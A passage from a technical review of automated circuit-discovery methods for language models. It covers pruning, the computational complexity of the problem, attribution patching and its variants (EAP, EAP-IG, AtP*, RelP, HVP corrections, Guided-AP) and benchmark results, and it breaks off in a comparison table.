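The two prunings complement each other because contrastive pruning keeps heads that respond to the task, while ordinary FLAP keeps heads that the circuit needs but that behave similarly on both prompts.

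Andersen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with five tasks and 100 prompts per task. Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure used 60 to 93% less compute than path patching alone. Removing about half the heads can save more than half the compute because it leaves fewer senders and fewer receivers. With 44% of the heads left, about 19% of the sender-receiver pairs remain.

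However, the accelerated search cannot recover a head that pruning has discarded. Averaged over all models and tasks, its circuits contained 64% of the heads that full path patching found. They restored 70% of the logit difference, compared with about 75% for full path patching. The loss was severe for IOI in GPT-2 large, where full path patching found 193 heads and restored 93% of the logit difference. Pruning discarded 90 of those heads, and the final circuit of 92 heads restored only 68%.

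However, the accelerated method is sometimes right to omit a head that path patching keeps. For gendered pronouns in the same model, it kept 23 heads where path patching kept 73, and the smaller circuit restored more of the logit difference (80% against 74%). Path patching had evidently included heads that the task did not need, so its circuits are an imperfect standard. Both versions covered only attention heads, leaving out the MLPs that tasks such as recalling facts rely on heavily.

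Another way to narrow the search is to begin with whole layers. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, ablated windows of five adjacent layers in Gemma-9B and kept the most sensitive layers. They then restored random groups of heads from those layers, ten groups per round. If the worst group restored too little of the score, they dropped its heads; otherwise they halved the group size. This needs only tens of tests per stage, but a useful head can be dropped because it was randomly placed in a poor group. Unusually, the score measured how well a simple classifier could separate right from wrong examples using the model's final-layer activations. A head can affect this score without affecting the model's answer.

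### Lower precision

Running the model in 16-bit arithmetic speeds up any of these searches. Bhaskar and colleagues used BF16, a 16-bit format, for CodeLlama-13B. Training a mask can tolerate some rounding error because thousands of small updates partly average it out. ACDC is less suited to 16-bit arithmetic because it bases each permanent decision on a single comparison.

BF16 keeps between two and three significant digits, so a logit near 20 can change only in steps of 0.125. An edge that shifts such a logit by 0.05 may appear to have no effect, or more than twice its true effect. Computing the final logits and the score in 32-bit arithmetic removes this rounding, but not the errors from earlier layers. Averaging over many prompts reduces those errors but requires more passes.

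### How hard is the problem in the worst case?

Every method so far is a heuristic, with no guarantee of finding the smallest circuit. Efficient methods probably can't offer that guarantee. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many natural versions of the problem are NP-hard for circuits of neurons in multi-layer perceptrons. No algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved.

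One of their proofs shows how interactions between neurons make small circuits hard to find. It starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a group contains k people who all know each other, given a list of who knows whom. They build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A pair neuron is active only if the neurons of both people are present, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active. A circuit with k person neurons and k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons, plus the input and output, preserves the output only if those k people all know each other. Finding a circuit that small therefore solves the original problem.

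| Question about a network of neurons | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the model's output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that does so on every possible input? | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Is there a set of at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons whose patching produces a target output on given inputs? | NP-complete |
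| Can the output on one input survive every ablation of up to k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete, but manageable if the set is small |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron in it whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time |

Searching for pairs is not intractable in the formal sense, because N²/2 tests is a polynomial number. But testing every set of k components takes roughly N^k/k! passes, which grows quickly with k. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can in general keep the exponent of N fixed as k grows. Making the network shallow does not help, and no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest circuit with a guaranteed error.

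The problem in the last row of the table is tractable because binary search can solve it. With the neurons in any order, a circuit made of the first n works when n covers the whole network and fails when n is zero, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range of n finds such a point in about 19 tests for the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons it does not need. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal. They argue that ACDC is suited to finding them, and that this explains why its results can be useful without being minimal.

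These worst-case results show that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but not that it fails on trained language models. The networks in the proofs are built to encode hard puzzles, and training may produce structure that is easier to search. For example, if many different circuits can produce a behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one, although the researcher then has several competing explanations. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete versions into SAT, the problem of satisfying a set of logical conditions, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. Circuit studies also usually accept some loss of performance, while the proofs require the output to match exactly.

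Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easy cases. They cite experiments in which heuristics returned unfaithful or needlessly large circuits, and results varied with the task and settings. A hard problem could explain those failures, but so could weak heuristics. Edge Pruning found an IOI circuit with a divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for an ACDC circuit of the same size, so at least part of ACDC's error there came from its search method.

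## Can one backward pass stand in for thousands of ablations?

Most of the searches above still run the model thousands or millions of times. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each ablation without running it. It multiplies the sensitivity of the output score to each component's activation by how much the ablation would change that activation. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda presents the method as a quick way to find candidates to confirm by exact ablation.

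### From a gradient to an estimated effect

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Let S(x) be the output score when the researcher sets the activation to x and everything after it recomputes. The exact single effect is

Δ(i) = S(a) − S(a′)

Close to a, the score follows roughly a straight line. Its slope is the gradient g, taken at the clean activation:

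S(a′) ≈ S(a) + g · (a′ − a)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Putting the second line into the first gives the estimate:

Δ(i) ≈ g · (a − a′)

Three runs supply everything in this formula, for every component at once:

1. A forward pass on the contrasting prompt gives every a′.
2. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every a.
3. A backward pass from the clean score gives every g.

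One backward pass is enough because it computes the gradients for all heads and neurons as it moves from the output to the input, using each layer's gradients to compute those of the layer below. Each component then needs only one short multiplication.

The backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four in total. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster for GPT-2 XL, where testing each of the 1,200 heads separately at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 ablations. For the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, exact ablations, one neuron at a time, on 100 prompts would take about 49 GPU-hours. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of 400 forward passes, or under two seconds at the same speed.

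Suppose two components have activations x and y, and the score is 4x + y². The clean prompt gives x = 1 and y = 1.2, and the contrasting prompt gives x = 0.5 and y = 1. At the clean values, the gradient of the score is 4 with respect to x and 2.4 with respect to y.

| Component | Gradient × change | Estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 × 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| y | 2.4 × 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

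The estimate for x is exact because the score is linear in x. The estimate for y is slightly off because the score curves.

### The same gradients score every edge

A receiver's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry. Changing one term of a sum changes the total by the same amount, so the score is exactly as sensitive to any one edge as to the receiver's whole input. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, this gives

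effect of the edge ≈ (gradient at v's input) · (u's clean output − u's contrasting output)

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all edges and keeps the k with the largest absolute scores. EAP uses the same three runs as before but computes more products. Llama-3.1-8B has 1.59 million edges and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so the products for a 15-token prompt take about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, slightly less than one more forward pass. Scoring every edge on 100 prompts therefore takes the equivalent of about 500 forward passes, compared with up to 159 million for ACDC.

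None of this measures how pairs of components interact. The estimate for several heads in one layer is the sum of their separate estimates, which leaves out any interaction between those heads. Nanda therefore considers the method badly suited to studying how components work together.

### Where the straight line fails

The estimate can be badly wrong when the clean activation is on a flat part of a curve. Attention weights are a common case. A head computes a match score for each earlier position, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one position matches far better than the rest, the softmax is saturated, meaning that position's weight is nearly 1 and hardly responds to small changes in the scores.

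Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two positions with match scores z and 0. The first position gets weight 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let the output score be 4 times this weight, with z = 8 on the clean prompt and z = −2 on the contrasting prompt.

- The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.1192, so the exact effect is 3.52.
- The slope of the output score at z = 8 is only 0.00134.
- The estimate is 0.00134 × 10, or 0.013, about 260 times too small.

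The estimate can also be too high. If z goes from 0 to −10, the slope at the start is 1 and the estimate is 10, but the exact effect is 2. An overestimate does little harm if the researcher then runs exact ablations on the top candidates, which will reveal the error. An underestimate is worse because it can keep a component out of the top candidates, so the researcher never tests it.

The estimates can also be inaccurate when the change is large. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Nanda found them good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. Each layer first rescales the stream by its overall size, so replacing the entire stream also changes the scaling, which a linear estimate captures badly. The first MLP acts as part of the token's embedding (its starting vector), and a point halfway between the embeddings of two words may not be a meaningful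 input to the model.

The method fails completely with some scores. KL divergence from the full model is at its minimum, zero, on the clean run, so every gradient is zero and every component appears to have no effect. Syed and colleagues therefore used scores such as the logit difference.

In the same paper, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in exact edge effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, and were on average about twice as large as the exact effects. Even so, EAP recovered the manually found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the result further on the documentation task, the only one where the paper tested this.

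### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope over several points between the contrasting and clean prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combined this older technique with EAP to form EAP-IG. Let x be the token vectors of the clean prompt and x′ those of the contrasting prompt. EAP-IG runs the model on the m blends x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m, and replaces g with the average of the m gradients. With the recommended m = 5, EAP-IG takes about 3.4 times as much compute as EAP on a short prompt. The factor is less than five because the run on the contrasting prompt and the edge products happen only once.

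In the softmax example, blending z directly gives the five values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Averaging the slopes at these values gives an estimate of 3.00, much closer to the exact 3.52 than 0.013 was. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) instead takes each gradient at the midpoint of its step. The five values become −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the estimate rises to 3.57. Using midpoints requires no extra computation, and the error of the average shrinks with the square of the number of steps, rather than only in proportion to the number of steps as it does with the original spacing.

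However, EAP-IG does not simply converge on the exact single effects as m grows, because blending the prompts moves all components together, while a single ablation moves one and lets the rest respond. Moving them together can be an advantage. In the toy transformer of Conmy and colleagues, either of two heads is enough to keep the output at 1, so both exact single effects are zero. The gradient on the clean run is also zero, so plain attribution patching misses both heads. If the blend moves both heads' outputs from 0 to 1 together, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each head then scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect of 1.

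Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, always higher than EAP's, although EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the size of those effects more accurately. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the essential edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG kept. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% faithfulness, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80%.

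The comparison also shows that a circuit can resemble a known one without working. EAP circuits contained many of the same components as the reference circuits, yet some did not work, because one missing edge can disable the rest.

### Repairing saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant. Their improved version, AtP\*, corrects two causes of such misses.

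To correct for saturated attention when ablating a head's query or key, researchers can recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them. In the softmax example, the weight falls by 0.8805 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 4, so the estimate is 3.52, the exact answer. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes. A related precaution for neurons, which takes no extra compute, is to score each neuron's output, after its nonlinear function, instead of its input, because the final score is closer to linear in the output.

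The other correction, GradDrop, deals with paths whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 5.0 to the score directly and subtracts 4.5 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

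If the model in this example has 12 layers, blocking the later layer gives 5.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.05. The result is 5.5/11 = 0.5. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the component no longer looks negligible. GradDrop needs as many extra backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

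Both corrections can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They set aside the top-ranked components and ablated random subsets of the others. For each remaining component, they compared the average effect of subsets that included it with that of subsets that did not. They then used a statistical test to put an upper limit on the largest effect still missing. The check relies on effects being roughly additive. If each component enters a subset with probability p and only pairs interact, the comparison measures the component's single effect plus p times the sum of its pair interactions. Using small subsets keeps p, and therefore this bias, low.

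Kramár et al. (2024) tested attribution patching and its corrected version, AtP\*, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They counted the passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects, including an exact ablation to verify each candidate. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than alternatives such as testing components in random order or ablating them in groups. AtP\* needed fewer still, and it ranked only a small minority of components too low. GradDrop, one of the corrections in AtP\*, helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because paths that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another. When averaging over many prompts, they recommend using only the attention correction for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

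Verifying the estimates is practical because only the highest-ranked neurons need to be ablated. In Llama-3.1-8B, estimating every neuron's effect and then ablating the top 1,000 would take about 1,000 passes per prompt, compared with 458,752 to ablate every neuron.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the three runs of attribution patching but changes the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) based the method on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of explaining predictions that sends the output score back through the network using a specific rule for each type of layer. In practice, the rules treat certain factors as constants.

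GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's neurons, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) that rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. At x = −0.75 the curve is near its lowest point, so the gradient is almost zero, yet setting x to 0 changes the output by 0.17. RelP holds Φ(x) fixed at 0.23 and estimates the change as 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17, which matches the actual size. It also holds the divisor that rescales the residual stream fixed. In newer models that multiply two branches of an MLP together, RelP gives each branch half the credit.

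Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts whose contrasting prompts swap the two names. The table shows the correlation with the exact effects for some of their models, where 1 would be perfect agreement up to scale:

| Model | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP |
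|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP almost completely corrects the MLP estimates in GPT-2. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, it is better than attribution patching but still inaccurate. Its correlation with the exact MLP effects is 0.622, so its estimates explain only about 39% of the variation in those effects. The strong results on GPT-2 therefore do not carry over to every larger model, although results from one 7-billion-parameter model on one task cannot show whether size is the cause.

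The experiments also left the softmax unchanged, so saturated attention remains a problem. An existing relevance rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, which would hide every effect that a query or key has through them.

### Splitting activations without a gradient

Contextual decomposition, which Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) apply to transformers in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, works forwards through the model. It splits a source head's output into an irrelevant part, which is the head's average output, and a relevant part, which is the difference from that average. It then carries both parts through the later layers. Each matrix multiplication applies to the parts separately, and any added constant is divided between them in proportion to their sizes. At every step, the two parts add up to the model's actual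 activation. The ratio of their sizes at a target component measures how much the source head matters to that component.

When the method multiplies two split quantities, it counts the mixed terms as irrelevant. Suppose a query of 3 has a relevant part of 1 and an irrelevant part of 2, and a key of 4 has a relevant part of 3 and an irrelevant part of 1. Their product is 12, of which the method counts 1 × 3 = 3 as relevant and the other 9 as irrelevant. But ablating the source would remove both relevant parts and leave 2 × 1 = 2, a drop of 10. The relevant and irrelevant parts of the product add up to it exactly, as Hsu and colleagues emphasise, but the relevant part is not the effect of an ablation.

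The search starts at the model's output, finds the heads most relevant to it, makes those heads the new targets and repeats. On IOI, date completion and the Python documentation task, it took seconds where ACDC often took hours. Its scores ranked a randomly chosen head from inside the manual circuits above one from outside about 97% of the time. The tests covered only attention heads. The amount of computation grows with the number of heads, because each round propagates a separate split for every candidate.

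The table compares the methods for one short prompt pair in Llama-3.1-8B, counting a backward pass as two forward passes:

| Method | Runs | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| EAP-IG with 5 steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | 16, plus about 1 for the edge products |
| AtP\* | as attribution patching, plus the attention correction and 32 backward | up to 70 |
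| Contextual decomposition, heads | 1,024 two-part propagations in the first round | over 1,000 |
| Exact ablation, heads | 1,024 forward, plus 2 | 1,026 |
| Exact ablation, neurons | 458,752 forward, plus 2 | 458,754 |

Exact ablation of whole heads in a model of this size takes so little compute that the gradient methods are mainly a convenience. These methods matter most for neurons, edges and individual token positions.

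### Results on a common benchmark

Comparisons between these methods used to rely on different tasks and scores. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) standardised them, and found attribution methods and learned masks the best at finding circuits. It builds circuits of several sizes from a method's scores and measures how much of the full model's logit difference each one keeps, with 0 for a fully ablated model and 1 for the intact one. Two numbers summarise the resulting curve:

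- Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between the curve and 1. Zero is best.
- Circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average height of the curve. Higher is better, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

A shared task in 2025 invited new methods, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published the scores. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with matched contrasting prompts:

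| Task | CMD: random scores | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| School science, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| School science, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

EAP-IG is ahead on all five tasks by CPR, but plain EAP matches or beats it on four of them by CMD, with less than a third of the compute. The CPR and CMD scores must describe different circuits, since a curve that stays within 0.01 of 1 on average cannot have an average height of 2.08. This is probably because keeping only helpful edges raises CPR, while a good CMD score requires keeping the harmful ones too.

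The very low CMD values are weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits. CMD weights all circuit sizes equally, from none of the edges to all of them, so a method whose circuits failed completely below 1% of the edges would have a CMD only about 0.01 higher. Edge Pruning's circuits in CodeLlama-13B kept less than 0.04% of the edges, and performance at that size barely affects CMD.

The results include exact edge patching only for the two smallest models, GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it scores a CPR of 2.30, ahead of EAP-IG's 1.85 and EAP's 1.20. In Qwen it scores 1.21, behind EAP-IG's 1.63. Ranking edges by their exact individual effects therefore does not always give the best circuit. Such a ranking ignores interactions, and EAP-IG may benefit from changing many components at once, as in the toy transformer.

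The best new entries combined or filtered existing scores. Mondorf and colleagues averaged three versions of EAP with an Edge Pruning mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. This raised CPR on IOI to 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen, but they submitted no results for the larger models.

### How much the circuit depends on prompts and settings

Nikankin and colleagues found in their entry to the shared task that an edge's estimated effect can change sign from one sample of prompts to another. They rescored the edges on many resamples of the training prompts and dropped those whose sign was unstable. Together with a new way of choosing edges, this gave some of the lowest CMD scores on IOI. But on the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1-8B, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. That task has only 110 training prompts, which may be too few to tell an unstable edge from a useful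 one.

The replacement value also affects the results. When EAP scored edges in GPT-2 small using mean activations instead of a matched contrasting prompt, its CMD on IOI rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Part of that gap comes from the test, which always ablated with contrasting prompts. The results also depend on what EAP-IG blends. On the hard science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, its CMD was 0.22 when it blended the prompts and 0.37 when it blended internal activations.

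Recent papers still differ in how they turn gradients into a ranking. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores each component directly, using the log-probability of the correct answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores the edges first, then adds up the absolute values of those that touch a component. The two methods can rank components differently even with the same gradients and the same output score. If a head has two outgoing edges with estimated effects of +2 and −2, its direct score is 0 but its edge-based score is 4, so it would rank last by the first method and possibly near the top by the second.

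## How can a few extra passes repair the gradient estimates?

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the output score changes nonlinearly between the clean activation and its replacement. A researcher can correct the estimates by computing the curvature, or by ablating a few components exactly and using the errors in their gradient estimates to adjust the rest. Either method takes more compute than the gradient alone, and is worthwhile only if it reduces the error more than spending the same compute on exact ablations would.

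### Adding the curvature term

Let δ = a′ − a be the change that an ablation makes to one component's activation. Zhang and Wang split the resulting change in the score into three terms:

S(a′) − S(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate, with its sign reversed because Δ(i) subtracts the ablated score from the intact one. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each entry of the gradient changes with each entry of the activation. The product δᵀHδ is a single number that measures the curvature of the score in the direction of the ablation. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of δ, so when δ is small enough, the curvature term accounts for nearly all of the estimate's error.

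In the earlier example with a score of 4x + y², ablating y changed y from 1.2 to 1. The gradient estimate of the effect was 0.48, and the exact effect was 0.44. The second derivative with respect to y is 2, so the curvature term is ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 0.04. Subtracting this from the estimate gives the exact effect.

For a vector of 4,096 numbers, H has 16.8 million entries. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives Hδ without computing them all:

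1. Run the clean prompt forwards and backwards to get the gradient g, and keep the record of that computation so that the software can differentiate g in turn.
2. Multiply g by δ to get the single number g · δ.
3. Run a second backward pass to differentiate that number with respect to the activation. Because δ is fixed, the result is Hδ.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ and halve it to get the curvature term.

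An ICLR Blogposts tutorial explains that a Hessian-vector product (HVP) should take about as much compute as a gradient, up to a modest constant factor. Zhang and Wang found that the correction made attribution patching take 2.8 to 2.9 times as long on two Pythia models.

### Taking several steps

One correction is not enough when the activation changes a lot. In the earlier softmax example, when the match score z fell from 8 to −2, the exact effect was 3.52 but attribution patching estimated 0.013. The curve is nearly flat at z = 8 and its curvature there is also tiny, so the correction raises the estimate only to 0.08.

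Multi-step HVP divides the change into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and curvature term at the start of each. With five steps, the starting points are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the estimate is 3.80, or 8% too high. The limit on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K², while the compute grows in proportion to K.

Zhang and Wang tested both versions on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The last column is for a version of integrated gradients that moves one head at a time, while EAP-IG moves everything together.

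| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, 1 step | HVP, 5 steps | Per-head integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, date completion | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | not run |
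| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run |

The correction removes most of the error on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, the activations change so much that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. Five steps bring the error below its original level, and using more than ten improves it little further.

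The estimates for factual recall barely improve in any model, and too few steps are probably not the reason. Multi-step HVP and integrated gradients should both approach the exact effect as the steps get finer, but in Gemma-2-2B both remain about 40% off while agreeing to within 0.1 percentage points. Because two different methods level off at the same wrong answer, the cause may be a mismatch between what they estimate and what the reference ablations measured.

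Better estimates also gave better circuits in most tests. With five steps, the method found 83.2% of the true top five heads on date completion in GPT-2 small, up from 70.1%. On MIB, five-step edge scores beat EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model in that comparison, where EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.29 against 2.15 for the five-step scores.

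### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the layers after the component. They compared the curvature of the output score with respect to a neuron's input with the curvature of that neuron's own nonlinear function. The output score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Using the neuron's own curvature as the correction gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that a correction must account for the whole network, which an HVP does because it differentiates through every later layer.

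That conclusion is too strong for neurons. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% for changes to a neuron's input but 4.3% for changes to its output. Only the neuron's nonlinear function lies between those two points, so it must cause most of the error. The near-zero correlation may be partly due to the paper's formula for the local correction, which omits the sensitivity of the final score to the neuron's output. This sensitivity varies widely between neurons and can be negative.

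The HVP correction reduced the error for neuron inputs from 35.2% to 11.7%. Scoring neuron outputs instead gave an error of 4.3% with no extra compute, and adding the correction lowered that only to 4.0%.

### Screen, flag, fix

Correcting every component may be unnecessary, so Zhang and Wang define a reliability score that compares the curvature term with the original estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

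An R near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, and an R near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. In the two examples above, R is 0.08 for y² and about 5 for the softmax. The softmax example shows that R can identify a bad estimate even when a single correction cannot repair it.

The procedure screens all components with attribution patching, flags those whose R exceeds a threshold, and corrects only those. On IOI, for example, it flags head L4H11 in GPT-2 small, whose R of 1.32 is far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The head's exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching gives 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which recovers about two-fifths of the missing effect.

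The score produces more false alarms than misses. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads with R above 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with a reported 28% of the compute. This saving is hard to accept as it stands, because R contains the curvature term, so anyone who has computed R for a component can add the correction without extra passes. Selecting heads by R saves compute only if the fix needs more compute than this correction, as a multi-step correction or an exact ablation does, or if an approximation of R that takes less compute is good enough.

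### One HVP per component, or one for all?

Zhang and Wang present the HVP as the only second-order correction that is practical at 8 billion parameters. Running ten-step integrated gradients separately for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt. They estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task, while the one-step HVP took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours.

Exact ablation of the same heads is much faster than either, taking 0.1 to 0.2 GPU-hours for 100 prompts, and has no approximation error. The 25-day figure also looks high. Zhang and colleagues later measured the speed of integrated gradients on Gemma-2-9B with the same type of GPU, and at that speed, ten steps for 1,024 heads on 50 prompts would take about 10 hours.

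The HVP would save a great deal if one product could serve all components, as one backward pass does for the gradient. An appendix by Zhang and Wang describes such a calculation, which changes every component together, computes one HVP and reads off each component's share. But the share of component i is

½ × sum over all j of δ(i)ᵀ H(i,j) δ(j)

where H(i,j) holds the second derivatives that involve both i and j. Only the term with j = i belongs to the single effect of i. The others come from its interactions with other components.

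For example, with the earlier toy score a × b, attribution patching correctly estimates each single effect as 1. The joint HVP assigns each component half of the interaction, which changes both estimates to 0.5. Their sum now matches the effect of ablating both components, but neither estimate matches the effect of ablating one alone.

These cross terms are large in real models. Zhang and colleagues measured them on IOI in Qwen3-8B. For the median head, the combined size of the cross terms (the square root of their summed squares) was 5.8 times the head's own curvature in a group of 32 heads and 77 times among all 1,152.

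Giving each component's change a random sign and averaging over many HVPs makes the cross terms cancel, since each is as likely to add as to subtract. However, the noise falls only with the square root of the number of HVPs. When the noise from one HVP is 77 times the median head's own curvature, reducing it to the size of that curvature would take about 6,000 HVPs. Computing each head's curvature separately would take 1,152.

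The running times suggest that Zhang and Wang used one HVP per head for their main results. At the later paper's speed of about 0.07 seconds per HVP, one joint HVP for each of 200 prompts would take about 15 seconds, while one per head would take about 4 hours. Their accuracy figures are therefore probably for the slower per-head version, and the accuracy of the joint version is uncertain.

### Correcting many estimates with a few exact ablations

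Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses exact ablations instead of curvature. Each exact ablation gives a component's true effect and also the error of its estimate. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons in a layer tend to have the same sign, so a small sample can correct the rest. With a budget of 256 ablations per layer, the procedure is:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer with attribution patching.
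2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight at random from each group.
3. Ablate these 64 neurons one at a time and find the median of their errors (exact effect minus estimate).
4. Spend the other 192 ablations on the neurons with the largest estimates that are not in the sample.
5. Report the exact effects of the 256 ablated neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

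The correction depends on choosing the ablated neurons at random. When Zhang and colleagues instead ablated only the neurons with the largest estimates and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings, because neurons with large estimates do not have typical errors. The median also did better than the mean in all nine settings, since a few very large errors distort the mean.

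The comparison was with a simple alternative that spends the same running time on ablating the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the others uncorrected. The table shows how much lower the average error was with Guided-AP:

| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual recall | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
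| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The same 256 ablations thus still help in the 32-billion-parameter model, where they cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. But the errors are already so small that rounding affects the measured gains. Rescoring the same estimates against references that used 64-bit arithmetic for the final step reduced the gains to between 4% and 23%.

A direct comparison on IOI in Gemma-2-9B puts these methods next to HVP correction. The error is the sum of the absolute errors in a layer as a percentage of the sum of its exact absolute effects:

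| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
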